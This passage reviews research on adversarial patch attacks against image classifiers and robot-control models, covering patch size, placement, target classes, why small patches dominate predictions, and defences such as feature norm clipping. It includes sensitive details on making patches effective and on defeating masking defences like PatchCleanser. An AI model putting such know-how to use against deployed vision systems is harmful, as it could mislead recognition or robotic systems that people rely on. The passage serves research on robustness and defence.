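Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, pasted a round toaster patch covering 5% of the picture into all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.13% to 55.04%. This apparently weaker result isn't directly comparable with the others at 5%, because accuracy doesn't show how many pictures the model classified as toasters. The researchers also made the patch in a single pass over those same images, and they appear to have saved the patched pictures while the optimisation was still running, so many would contain an unfinished patch.

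In 2025, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* tested the patches of Pintor and colleagues at smaller sizes. At random locations, the "plate" patch caused ResNet-50 to mislabel 39% of the images it had classified correctly when the patch was 50 pixels wide. At 25 pixels, or 1.25% of the image, the rate was 19%. For ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, the rate fell from 57% to 22%. Shrinking a patch blurs a pattern optimised for a larger size, so the 25-pixel figures probably understate what a patch made for 1.25% of the image could do.

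A larger patch does not always work better. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate patches 32 and 64 pixels wide for 224-pixel images, covering 2.04% and 8.16% of the image. At random locations, the attack on ResNet-50 produced the target class 5.0% of the time with the small patch and 8.7% with the large one. Placing the patch where a heat map marked the most influential region raised both rates above 97%. On DenseNet-121, a patch in the centre did worse at 64 pixels (79.7%) than at 32 (91.5%). The difference in area does not explain that drop, so it probably comes from the training of the generator. The results table also gives identical figures, to two decimal places, for two different networks at random locations. This suggests a copying error, so the individual numbers need to be treated with caution.

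Two recent studies varied patch size on robot-control models, which are not classifiers but turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The studies show how differently success can grow with size. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attackers had full access to the model. Their success rate was modest up to 1% coverage, then jumped to 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%, and stayed at 100% for larger patches. Results across the three random seeds varied most between 2% and 3% coverage, so a single run in that range is weak evidence.

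*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested a universal patch on a different model from the one used to make it, and the patch's effect grew much more gradually with size. The robot still completed 79.75% of its tasks with a 3% patch in view, 61.5% with a 5% patch and 20.75% with a 10% patch. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the contrast fits Brown and colleagues' view that an unfamiliar model requires a larger patch.

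| Study | Coverage | Setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2017 | about 10% | universal, white-box, random locations | attack wins | about 90% |
| Brown and colleagues, 2017, disguised | about 35% | same | attack wins | about 90% |
| Karmon and colleagues, 2018 | 1.97% | universal, white-box, corner, valid pixel values | target ranks first | 74.1% |
| Pintor and colleagues, 2022 | 4.98% | universal, made on three other networks, tested on Inception v3 | target ranks first | 10.6% |
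| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022 | 5% | made on ResNet-50 | accuracy | fell from 76.13% to 55.04% |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, 2025 | 1.25% and 4.98% | universal, made on other networks, ResNet-50, random locations | any wrong label | 19% and 39% |
| Dutta and Zhang, 2025 | 2%, 4% and 14% | one patch per image, white-box, chosen location | target ranks first | 72.2%, 90.7% and 99.4% |
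| Kazoom and colleagues, 2025 | 2.04% and 8.16% | generated patches, ResNet-50, random locations | target ranks first | 5.0% and 8.7% |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch*, 2025 | 3% and 10% | universal, made on another robot-control model | tasks still completed | 79.75% and 20.75% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026 | 2% and 5% | white-box, robot-control model | attack success rate | 77% and 99% |

In the rows with 4% to 5% coverage, results range from about 11% to 99%, and they vary almost as widely at 2%. Coverage alone therefore predicts very little. Access to the attacked model, the patch's location and the measure of success all have a large effect.

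### What coverage means at a distance

For a sticker in the world, coverage depends on where the camera is. Suppose a square sticker of width $s$ faces a camera at distance $d$, and the square picture that reaches the classifier spans an angle of view $\theta$. Then the coverage is

$$c = \left( \frac{s}{2d \tan(\theta/2)} \right)^2$$

Doubling the distance between the camera and a sticker cuts the share of the picture the sticker covers to a quarter. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a sticker 10 cm wide covers 10% of the picture from 27 cm away and 2% from 61 cm. From 5 metres, it covers 0.03% and is about 4 pixels wide in a 224-pixel input. At that distance, a sticker would have to be 1.8 metres wide to cover 10% of the picture, or about 80 cm wide to cover 2%. Turning the sticker away from the camera also reduces its coverage.

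A patch can therefore easily cover 10% of the image on a tabletop, where the camera is close and the sticker can lie beside the banana. In a street or a large room, the patch has to be close to the camera or as large as a poster.

If the system first crops the image to one object, such as a road sign, and classifies only that crop, a sticker that covers a tenth of the sign will cover about a tenth of a tight crop at any distance. From farther away, though, fewer camera pixels record the sticker, so its pattern loses fine detail.

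Sharma and colleagues report that patches against object detectors, which search the whole frame, were less effective when the objects were farther away and more effective when the patches were larger.

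## Does it matter where the patch sits and which class it targets?

The target class usually matters more than the position. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) used the method of Brown and colleagues to make patches for 100 ImageNet classes against ResNet-50. With random placement, success rates ranged from about 6% for "alp" to 98% for "banjo". Moving the same patches between important and unimportant parts of the picture usually changed the rate by much less.

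### Moving a patch across the picture

Karmon and colleagues slid network-domain patches for 14 target classes across 100 unseen images, two pixels at a time, and recorded Inception v3's output at each position. There are about 16,600 positions per image if the patch stays inside the frame. On average, the network no longer predicted the original class at 97% of positions, and it gave the target class a score of at least 0.9 at 83% of positions.

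The bottom right corner seems worse than average for a patch, since network-domain patches reached 0.9 there in only 43% of trials. Perhaps fewer units in the network's later layers respond to a corner than to the middle.

The 83% includes positions on top of the object, and Karmon and colleagues ran the sweep only with pixel values outside the range an image file can store. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* describes a similar sweep with valid pixel values, using the ready-made patches of Pintor and colleagues on ResNet-50. The full sweep would cover 50,000 images, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions, or about 19 billion predictions. The first release holds about 100 million predictions, so it can contain only a small part of the planned sweep.

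In this sweep, which patch works better depends on whether the attacker can choose its position. When the patches were 50 pixels wide and placed at random, the "plate" patch caused errors on 39% of images and the "electric guitar" patch on 32%. But 94% of images had at least one position where the guitar patch caused an error, compared with 84% for the plate patch.

These best-case figures should be interpreted cautiously because, for many images, a search over thousands of positions will find one where the patch causes an error. Even with patches shrunk to 10 pixels, the search found such a position in roughly 70% of images. Any wrong label counted as an error, so the figures don't measure how often the network predicted a particular class, such as plate or guitar.

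### Hiding the object or adding evidence

A patch can hide the object, which lowers the logit of the true class, or it can add evidence for another class, which raises that class's logit. For a true class $y$ and a target $t$, the final margin between them is

$$z_t(x') - z_y(x') = \underbrace{z_t(x) - z_y(x)}_{\text{clean image}} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_y(x')}_{\text{evidence lost}} + \underbrace{z_t(x') - z_t(x)}_{\text{evidence added}}$$

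The target outranks the true class when the sum is positive. Softmax probabilities alone can't separate the last two terms, so researchers need controls.

One control is a plain occluder, which covers pixels with a single colour. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, compared plain rectangles with textured squares. For each picture, a search procedure tried out positions and used only the network's output scores to improve them. With plain rectangles it also chose their size and colour. With textured squares it picked pieces from a collection of synthetic textures, 30 for each ImageNet class, which Yang and colleagues had generated to match the texture statistics of training photographs. These are the results on 1,000 images and ResNet-50, which classified 72.8% of them correctly before the attack:

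| Patch content | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Coverage | Images given the chosen target label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 0.0% | 5.4% | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| Texture of the target class | 0.3% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 10.0% |

Hiding about 5% of an image in the right places is enough to cause a wrong label, but plain patches rarely produce a chosen one. Covering more of the image doesn't help much. An older attack that placed grey rectangles by random search covered 71.5% of the image on average and produced the target label in only 23.2% of cases. The plain rectangles are an imperfect control, since about a quarter of the images still took the target label. Their colours and edges may have supplied some evidence for it.

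Training a network to tolerate covered pixels evidently isn't enough to make it resist a pattern designed to mislead it. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained networks on pictures with randomly coloured patches in random places, which should teach a network to cope with missing pixels. Optimised patches still caused errors on at least 94.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The training helped somewhat on German road signs, where the error under randomly placed patches fell from 95.4% to 69.2%.

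The most direct control is to keep the patch off the object. Karmon and colleagues put the patch in the corners because the main object is least likely to be there, though some objects will extend into a corner. Rao and colleagues kept the patch out of a central square 10 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, but a patch outside that square can still cover part of the object.

Fendley and colleagues supply better evidence. They used gradients to find the regions with the most and the least influence on the probability of the correct class, and optimised patches at high-influence, low-influence or random locations. They then tested each patch at all three. These are the average success rates for the 15 target classes in the middle of their ranking:

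| Optimised at | Tested at high influence | Tested at random | Tested at low influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Low influence | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

A patch optimised and tested at low-influence places did about as well (88.5%) as one optimised and tested at high-influence places (88.8%). If patches worked mainly by hiding the object's important features, the second patch should have done clearly better. The evidence a patch adds therefore seems to be enough to fool the classifier, as long as the attacker optimises the patch for the kind of place where it will be used.

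Fendley and colleagues recommend random locations for both making and placing the patch, and describe the gain from high-influence locations as slight and not statistically significant. That is fair for the 15 easiest targets, where moving from random to high-influence locations added only about one percentage point. Position mattered more for the weaker patches aimed at the 15 hardest targets. When optimised at random locations, these succeeded 42.7% of the time at high-influence locations and 23.8% at low-influence ones.

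By contrast, placement made a very large difference in the 2025 tests by Kazoom and colleagues. This could be because the generator had learned to make patches for one kind of location.

### Optimising the location for each image

Rao and colleagues optimised the location together with the content. Their attack is untargeted and makes a new patch, 8 by 8 pixels, for every 32-by-32 picture:

1. Start with random colours at a random place outside the central square.
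2. Change the patch's pixels to increase the classification error.
3. Try moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and measure the error each time.
4. Keep the move that increases the error most, or leave the patch where it is if no move helps.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Trying all four directions takes about five times as many passes through the network as leaving the patch in place. A version that tries one random direction per step needs fewer passes.

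On road signs, Rao and colleagues found that a patch fixed near the top left corner produced an error rate of 12.5%. Random placement raised the rate to 95.4%, and optimising the location raised it to 98.8%. Random placement already involved some searching over locations, because they made 33 attempts per picture, each from a new random place, and counted the picture as fooled if any attempt worked.

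On CIFAR-10, every version of the attack fooled an ordinary network almost every time, so a better location could add little. Location mattered more on networks trained on adversarial patches. Against a network trained on patches in one fixed place, a short attack produced an error rate of 35.3% with random placement and 48.4% with an optimised location.

A method that takes less computation keeps a universal pattern and changes only its position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* uses a separate network, trained to outline objects, to put the patch where it covers the most object. This requires no access to the attacked classifier. With the 50-pixel "plate" patch, the error rate on ResNet-50 was 46%, compared with 39% at random locations and 32% at the best of four preset ones. Across the four ordinarily trained networks, the gain over random placement was 6 or 7 points,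 slightly less than the 8 claimed in the paper. This gain may come entirely from hiding more of the object, since any wrong label counted as an error and the comparison included no plain patch.

### Spreading the patch out

An attacker can also divide the same area among many small pieces. In 2024, He, Ma and colleagues, in *DorPatch*, let the optimisation choose which parts of the picture to alter. It first treats the mask as adjustable transparency, with values between 0 and 1, and then keeps the strongest 7-by-7-pixel squares until it has used up the permitted area. At 3% coverage of a 224-by-224 picture, that is about 30 squares. A penalty on uneven density spreads the squares over the image. The optimisation then finishes their colours. (He and colleagues also limited how far the colours could change, which an ordinary patch attack does not do.)

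They compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They also ran the attacks against PatchCleanser, a defence that covers one region of the picture after another and compares the network's answers. With 3% coverage and masks just large enough for a compact patch of that size, these shares of the pictures kept their correct label:

| Attack | No defence | PatchCleanser |
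|---|---|---|
| One patch at a random fixed place | 6.2% | 89.1% |
| One patch with an optimised location | 4.7% | 89.5% |
| Dispersed patch, optimised with parts of the image hidden | 4.4% | 10.2% |
| Dispersed patch, optimised without hiding anything | 4.7% | 86.7% |

Against an undefended network, choosing a better location or dispersing the patch adds at most two points, because a single patch fitted to the picture already fools the network almost every time. Dispersion alone isn't enough to defeat the masking. The attack defeats it because He and colleagues optimised the pattern on 128 partly covered copies of the picture at every step, so it still works when a mask removes some of its pieces.

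### Why such attacks are usually not universal

Location-optimised and dispersed attacks generally require a new search for every image, because a spot that is vulnerable in one photograph may not be in another, and the pattern is adapted to the spot. Yang and colleagues' targeted attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 8,643 queries per image, using squares that each covered 4% of the image, even though the collection of textures could be reused.

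The attack is weaker when the patch's location isn't adapted to each picture. When Rao and colleagues computed a universal patch on CIFAR-10 with one location for all pictures, the error rate on the ordinary network was 74.8%, compared with about 100% for their image-specific patches. A dispersed patch could also be made universal, according to He and colleagues, by adding up the losses over many images, but the same arrangement of squares would then have to suit every picture. Their own comparisons used image-specific patches.

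### Easy and hard target classes

Karmon and colleagues also asked whether some classes are easier targets than others. Their table for image-domain patches covers 14 target classes and 40 source classes (the classes of the original pictures). The text describes each cell as a success rate, while the caption describes it as the average score of the target class. The caption is probably right, because the cells average about 0.58, which matches neither the 74.1% of trials in which the target ranked first nor the 28.3% in which it reached 90% confidence.

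The target class "baseball" scored at least 0.9 on 36 of the 40 source classes, while "volcano" never scored above 0.49 and averaged 0.11. Tree frog (0.81), muzzle (0.79) and jaguar (0.78) were also easy targets, while iPod (0.29, excluding pictures that already showed an iPod) and monitor (0.16) were hard ones.

The source class matters too. Pictures of academic gowns resisted every target, scoring 0.18 for "baseball" and almost zero for the rest. Hatchet pictures scored 0.50 for "baseball" and no more than 0.07 for any other target. Pictures of wings averaged 0.82 across the targets. Karmon and colleagues do not explain why some classes were resistant, and the cause may be a few particular photographs. If the table uses their 100 test images, each source class has only two or three.

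Karmon and colleagues conjecture that classes with a global structure, such as "volcano", are harder targets for a small patch than classes with a local structure, such as "baseball". This fits the high scores of the tree frog and the jaguar, whose skin or fur is recognisable from a small piece. But the support is weak, because there are only 14 targets, with one image-domain patch for each, and they did not rate the classes for local structure before looking at the results. The scale of the object could also explain the pattern. Baseballs often appear small in photographs, whereas a volcano usually fills much of the frame, so one only 42 pixels wide is unusual.

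Fendley and colleagues' 100 target classes allow a broader but still indirect check. With random placement, the 15 easiest targets averaged 94.8%, the middle 15 84.2%, and the 15 hardest 34.9%. "Alp" was the hardest, which agrees with the result for "volcano". "Oil platform" and "tobacco shop" were also in the hardest group. The easiest group included two dog breeds with distinctive coats, chow chow and Sussex spaniel.

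Other classes fit the conjecture less well. Gas mask, football helmet, banjo and power drill were easy targets, although people would probably recognise them by their overall shape. Their compactness fits the explanation based on scale, but motor scooter is also fairly compact and was among the hardest targets. Fendley and colleagues suggest scale, deformability and uniformity as possible causes and say the question needs further investigation.

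In a related test, Yang and colleagues found that textured patches worked just as well on a network trained to rely on shape, even though its training pictures had randomly replaced textures, which should have made the patches less effective. With squares covering 4% each, the attack reached the chosen label on all 1,000 pictures and covered 10.3% of the image on average, compared with 99.7% of pictures and 10.0% coverage on an ordinary ResNet-50. They don't break down the results by target class, so we can't tell which classes were easier. But since nearly every attempt succeeded, a target like "volcano" is probably difficult mainly for a single small patch that has to work on every picture.

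## How can a small region decide the whole prediction?

Many convolutional networks average the features from all parts of an image just before assigning a label. A patch can dominate that average by producing a few features much stronger than the rest. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) works out this idea mathematically, checks it on ResNet-50 and builds a defence on it. The explanation fits the measurements well, but it is incomplete because patches also fool networks that don't average in this way.

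### From pixels to a grid of features

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Together, these grids form the layer's feature map. The list of numbers at one grid position, or cell, is a feature vector. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50's last feature map has 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the picture.

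Global average pooling replaces the 49 vectors with their average. The final layer then computes the logit of each class $y$ from that average, using a weight vector $w_y$ and a constant $b_y$:

$$z_y = w_y \cdot \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} f_c \right) + b_y = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \left( w_y \cdot f_c + b_y \right)$$

Here $f_c$ is the feature vector at cell $c$, and $N$ is the number of cells. The two forms are equal because the final layer is linear. Each cell therefore has its own logits, as Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, and the image's logits are their mean.

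Karjauv computed these cell-level logits for several pretrained networks. In 94.3% of ImageNet validation images, ResNet-50 ranked the correct class first in at least one cell on the object. It did so in only 33.7% of all cells on objects. Most cells in the grid therefore rank some other class first, even when the network labels the image correctly.

Averaging normally makes small objects harder to classify. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ResNet-50 labelled 7.2% of the images correctly, but at least one cell gave the correct label in 38.9%. This comparison favors the cells, because they have 49 chances to be right. Karjauv's explanation is that weak or competing responses elsewhere dilute the strong response to a small object.

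An adversarial patch is also small, but its scores may be large enough to outweigh the rest of the image in the average, since a cell's logit has no upper limit. Suppose 48 cells each favour "banana" over "toaster" by 5. The one remaining cell can turn the result to "toaster" if it favours "toaster" by more than 240. A single cell could not do this if every cell had one equal vote.

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2020) prove in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* that the largest change an attacker can cause in a filter's output is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights, and that it grows with the size of the change to the input. The nearly invisible patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could change a colour value by at most 10 out of 255, while a patch can use the full range. A patch can therefore cause a change about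 25 times as large at the first layer.

### Why the influence stays near the patch

In theory, any pixel can influence any cell of ResNet-50's last feature map, because each layer widens the area that feeds into a cell. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives an example in which three layers of 3-by-3 filters make one output value depend on a 7-by-7 square of pixels, called its theoretical receptive field.

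The pixels in the square don't all matter equally. A pixel at the edge can reach the output by very few routes through the layers, but a pixel in the middle can reach it by many. Along a single row of the 7-pixel square, the numbers of routes are

$$1, \; 3, \; 6, \; 7, \; 6, \; 3, \; 1$$

In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes to the output and a corner pixel has one. If all filter weights are equal, the central pixel has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel.

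Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the region that has a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. They measure a pixel's influence by the derivative, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. For a stack of $n$ layers with equal weights and filters $k$ pixels wide, the influence approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

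$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n (k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical receptive field, by contrast, is $n(k-1) + 1$ pixels wide, so it grows linearly with the number of layers $n$. With 3-by-3 filters, going from 3 layers to 48 widens it from 7 pixels to 97, while the standard deviation rises only from 1.4 pixels to 5.7.

The proof needs strong conditions, such as identical weights in every layer, and Luo and colleagues left filters with fixed negative weights to future work. Their experiments agree with it reasonably well. They predicted that the effective field would grow as the number of layers to the power 0.5, and measured a power of 0.56. Training enlarges the field, and so does subsampling, in which a layer skips positions and returns a smaller map. In a network they trained to label the parts of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was about 100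 before training and about 150 afterwards.

Yu and colleagues used this result to predict where a patch changes the feature map. Derivatives describe small changes and a patch makes large ones, so they considered the straight path from the clean picture to the patched one, along which the patch gradually fades in. The total change in a feature equals the average derivative along this path multiplied by the change in the pixels. They assumed that this average derivative is about the same as the effective receptive field of ordinary pictures. Since only the pixels under the patch change, the features should change most at the patch, with the effect falling off around it roughly like a bell curve. Their measurements on ResNet-50 show this shape.

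### How strong the patch's features must be

If the patch changes only part of the map, the change there has to outweigh everything else. Yu and colleagues estimated how large it must be. Write $f_c$ for the feature vector of the clean picture at cell $c$ and $\Delta_c$ for the change that the patch causes there. For a true class $y$ and a target class $t$, the target wins if

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} (f_c + \Delta_c) \cdot (w_t - w_y) + b_t - b_y > 0$$

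Yu and colleagues dropped the constants $b$, which are usually small compared with the logits. They also assumed that the clean picture gives the target almost no support, so $f_c \cdot w_t \approx 0$. This leaves

$$\sum_{c} \left[ \Delta_c \cdot (w_t - w_y) - f_c \cdot w_y \right] > 0$$

A dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths, or norms, and the cosine of the angle between them. If the target's weight vector is no longer than the true class's, the attack can succeed only if

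$$\sum_{c} \Big[ \|\Delta_c\| \big( \cos(\Delta_c, w_t) - \cos(\Delta_c, w_y) \big) - \|f_c\| \cos(f_c, w_y) \Big] > 0$$

To get values for the cosines in the derivation, Yu and colleagues set $\cos(f_c, w_y)$ to 1, which assumes that training aligned every clean feature vector perfectly with the true class. For the patch, they used the largest difference between the two cosines that is possible when $w_t$ and $w_y$ are at right angles.

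That largest difference is $\sqrt{2}$. Let $u_t$ and $u_y$ be the cosines of the angles that $\Delta_c$ makes with the two weight vectors. Because the weight vectors are at right angles, $u_t^2 + u_y^2$ can't exceed 1. The difference $u_t - u_y$ is largest at $u_t = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_y = -1/\sqrt{2}$, which gives $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$. In this best case, the patch's features point halfway between "more toaster" and "less banana". A patch whose features supported "toaster" without counting against "banana" would reach a difference of 1.

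With these values the condition becomes

$$\sqrt{2} \sum_{c} \|\Delta_c\| > \sum_{c} \|f_c\|$$

Yu and colleagues define $R$ as the largest change at any cell divided by the average norm of the clean vectors. The result depends on how widely the change spreads, which a single number $S$ can express:

$$R = \frac{\max_c \|\Delta_c\|}{\text{mean}_c \, \|f_c\|}, \qquad S = \frac{\sum_c \|\Delta_c\|}{\max_c \|\Delta_c\|}, \qquad R > \frac{N}{\sqrt{2} \, S}$$

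$S$ works like a count of cells. It equals 1 if only one cell changes and $N$ if every cell changes equally. Yu and colleagues calculated the spread from the effective receptive field.

On a 7-by-7 map, $N/\sqrt{2}$ is about 34.6, which gives these minimum values:

| Spread of the change, $S$ | Minimum $R$ |
|---|---|
| 1 cell | 34.6 |
| 4 cells | 8.7 |
| 9 cells | 3.8 |
| 16 cells | 2.2 |
| 49 cells (the whole map) | 0.7 |

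The last row helps explain why a faint pattern over the whole image doesn't need unusually strong features. If the pattern can change every cell, the change at each one can be smaller than the vector already there. A patch changes fewer cells, so it has to change each one much more.

### What the measurements show

Yu and colleagues used Karmon and colleagues' method to make patches covering 5% of the image, and placed them at random locations in ImageNet pictures. For ResNet-50, they measured an effective receptive field with a radius of 71 pixels, from which they estimated a minimum $R$ of 2.2. The measured $R$ was above 2.2 in 99.2% of the pictures. The largest feature norms in patched pictures were also clearly separate from those in clean ones.

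These numbers are much smaller than the 34.6 for a single cell. On a 7-by-7 map, a minimum of 2.2 implies a spread of about 16 cells, a third of the map. The patch's pixels cover the area of only about 2.5 cells, so the network's layers have widened its influence roughly sixfold. The influence is therefore concentrated in a group of cells, rather than in one cell that outweighs the other 48.

The change also grew with depth. Averaged over images, $R$ was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the ends of ResNet-50's four main stages. Yu and colleagues used the average change at the patch's centre for the early layers, where the maps are finer and noisier. With a spread of 16 cells and an $R$ of 3.39, the changes caused by the patch add up to about 54 times the average clean norm. This almost equals the total for the 49 clean vectors, which is 49 times that norm.

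The 99.2% pass rate is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because features far stronger than necessary would also exceed the estimated minimum, and the theory doesn't predict how far above the minimum a patch will go. The measurements do show that patched pictures have unusually strong features at the patch, which other researchers have also found by different methods.

*BlurNet* (2019) reports that the first layer's feature maps spike where a road sign has a sticker made with Eykholt and colleagues' method. In face recognition, *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) sums the last layer's activations at each position and finds nearly all of the activation at the patch.

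*ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patches need these strong activations. It examined the 200 most active positions in the first layer's feature map for 10,000 ImageNet pictures. These positions formed a single cluster in about 75% of patched pictures, but more than three clusters in more than 75% of clean ones. Removing the clustered activations restored most of the correct labels on patched pictures and hardly affected clean pictures.

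Han and colleagues then made new patches with a penalty on first-layer activation, so that the attack had to work without strong activations in that layer. As they raised the penalty, the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%, while their detector still identified 82.1% of cases correctly. They attribute the drop in success to the influence of a small region fading in later layers unless it starts out strong.

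### Clipping the features

If strong features are what makes a patch work, limiting them should stop it. Yu and colleagues inserted a step called feature norm clipping after each block of the network. It shortens any feature vector longer than $\alpha$ times the average length in its map and leaves its direction alone:

$$g_c = \frac{f_c}{\|f_c\|} \, \min\left( \|f_c\|, \; \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c'} \|f_{c'}\| \right)$$

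In a 7-by-7 map with 48 vectors of length 1 and one of length 35, the average length is 1.69, so with $\alpha = 1.1$ the limit is 1.86. The long vector shrinks from 35 to 1.86 and the others keep their length.

However, the limit is relative to the average, which the patch itself raises. A vector of length 1,000 would still be about 23.5 long after clipping, about half the total length of the other 48. Clipping once therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on a patch's influence. In measurements on ResNet-50, the norm normally builds up from stage to stage, and clipping after every block makes this buildup harder.

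The clipping step has no weights to train, but the network needs a pass through the training data to update the statistics it uses to rescale features. Yu and colleagues made new patches against each clipped network, with full access to it. These are the shares of pictures the networks classified correctly without clipping and with it, at $\alpha = 1.1$ on ImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean pictures | Patch made with Brown and colleagues' method | Patch made with Karmon and colleagues' method |
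|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% → 73.3% | 0.3% → 59.6% | 0.3% → 59.5% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.9% → 74.3% | 0.4% → 59.6% | 0.3% → 59.0% |
| MobileNet v2, ImageNet | 71.6% → 65.5% | 4.7% → 49.5% | 4.8% → 48.9% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% → 92.7% | 28.1% → 54.7% | 27.2% → 54.9% |

On ImageNet, clipping made an attack that almost always worked fail most of the time, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10. According to the theory, this may be because a patch can influence a larger share of the feature map in a 32-pixel-wide image, so the attack depends less on extreme norms. Combining clipping with adversarial training, which trains a network on images containing simulated patches, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to about 68%, compared with 47% or less for adversarial training alone.

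Another defence in the same tests smooths regions of the picture where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, on the assumption that patches depend on such roughness. When the attackers accounted for the smoothing, ResNet-50's accuracy was 1.0% or less. Patches evidently depend much more on strong features than on rough textures.

Further tests agree with the theory. A long, thin patch spreads its influence along one direction, so clipping should help less. With a patch four times as wide as it was high, ResNet-50's accuracy (at $\alpha = 1.0$) was 55.4%, compared with 58.3% for a square one. Clipping also helped when the patch targeted classes other than "toaster", with accuracy between 55.7% and 63.3% for the three tested. In one failure, the true class was "chocolate sauce", and Yu and colleagues suspect that its faint texture produced features too weak to outweigh even the clipped patch.

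Clipping is an imperfect test of the explanation, though, because it also shrinks the gradient that flows back through every vector it shortens. An attacker who follows the clipped network's gradient gets a weaker signal, so some of the improvement may come from effective patches being harder to find, rather than from patches having less effect. Even with clipping, ResNet-50 lost about 14 points of accuracy to patches made against the clipped network, so some attacks succeed without extreme norms.

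Yu, Chen and colleagues extended the method in a 2025 journal article, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing*. The accompanying code, in jschenthu's GitHub repository *FNS*, has three variants of the suppression step. One uses the clipping value of 1.1 from the 2021 ImageNet experiments, and the other two use slightly higher values and an extra parameter. The code also applies the idea to object detection, with patches covering 8% of the picture. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence for networks with deliberately small receptive fields, also relies on the patch having to create a small region of abnormally high feature values.

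### How far to trust the formula

Although Yu and colleagues call 2.2 a lower bound, it is really an estimate, because the two best-case cosines push it in opposite directions. Assuming a perfect patch lowers the required $R$, and assuming perfect clean features raises it. If the clean cosine is $a$ and the patch's difference between cosines is $d$, the condition becomes

$$R > \frac{N}{S} \cdot \frac{a}{d}$$

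Yu and colleagues used $a = 1$ and $d = \sqrt{2}$, but $a = 0.5$ and $d = 0.71$ would give almost the same result. They acknowledge that neither cosine generally reaches its limit and argue that the ratio still agrees with the experiments. Karjauv's result for ResNet-50 suggests that real clean features are well short of perfect alignment, since only a third of the cells on an object favour its class.

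The vectors $w_t$ and $w_y$ are roughly perpendicular for most pairs of classes, according to Yu and colleagues, but this is less plausible for similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. If the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.5, the clean picture already supports the target to some extent. Including this in the algebra lowers the minimum for a single cell from 34.6 to 24.5. A patch should therefore need weaker features to turn one breed into another than to turn a banana into a toaster.

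The assumption about the length of the weight vectors fits universal patches less well. Yu and colleagues justify it by noting that the attacker can choose the target freely. But a universal patch has one target and has to work on pictures from all the other classes, so the assumption holds for every picture only if the target's weight vector is the shortest of the thousand. For pictures whose own class has a shorter vector than the target, the formula overestimates what the attack needs.

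Yu and colleagues also assume that the change a patch makes hardly depends on the picture, which then acts like random noise around a dominant signal. The idea comes from research on faint patterns that cover the whole image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the logits of the picture alone and the pattern alone with those of the two together. A patch's $\Delta_c$ must depend somewhat on the picture, because it includes the loss of whatever the patch covered. The assumption fails completely for a patch made for a single picture, yet clipping still left ResNet-50 with 50.6% accuracy against such patches, compared with 58.3% against universal ones. Yu and colleagues say they don't know why clipping works against single-picture patches.

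### Networks that do not average this way

VGG16, which labelled the tabletop photograph "toaster", has no global average pooling in its original design. It passes all 25,088 values of its last 7-by-7 feature map to a layer with separate weights for every cell. Brown and colleagues' patches still fooled it, so averaging can't be necessary for the attack.

A weaker version of the explanation still applies to VGG16. Its next layer also adds up contributions from all the cells, and nothing limits the size of one contribution, so a very long feature vector can still outweigh the others. But each cell has its own weights, so the effect of the same features depends on where the patch lands, and the formula for $R$ no longer follows. All four networks in the clipping experiments average their last feature map, so those experiments don't test whether strong features matter as much in VGG16.

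Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small tiles, fit the theory less well. They use attention to update each tile's vector with a weighted mix of other tiles' vectors, so information can cross the whole picture in one step. Karjauv found that in Swin, a transformer, at least one background cell favoured the object's class in 89.2% of pictures, but in only 35.8% when he covered the object. For ResNet-50 the figures were 34.5% and 28.7%. The object evidently influences the background much more in Swin.

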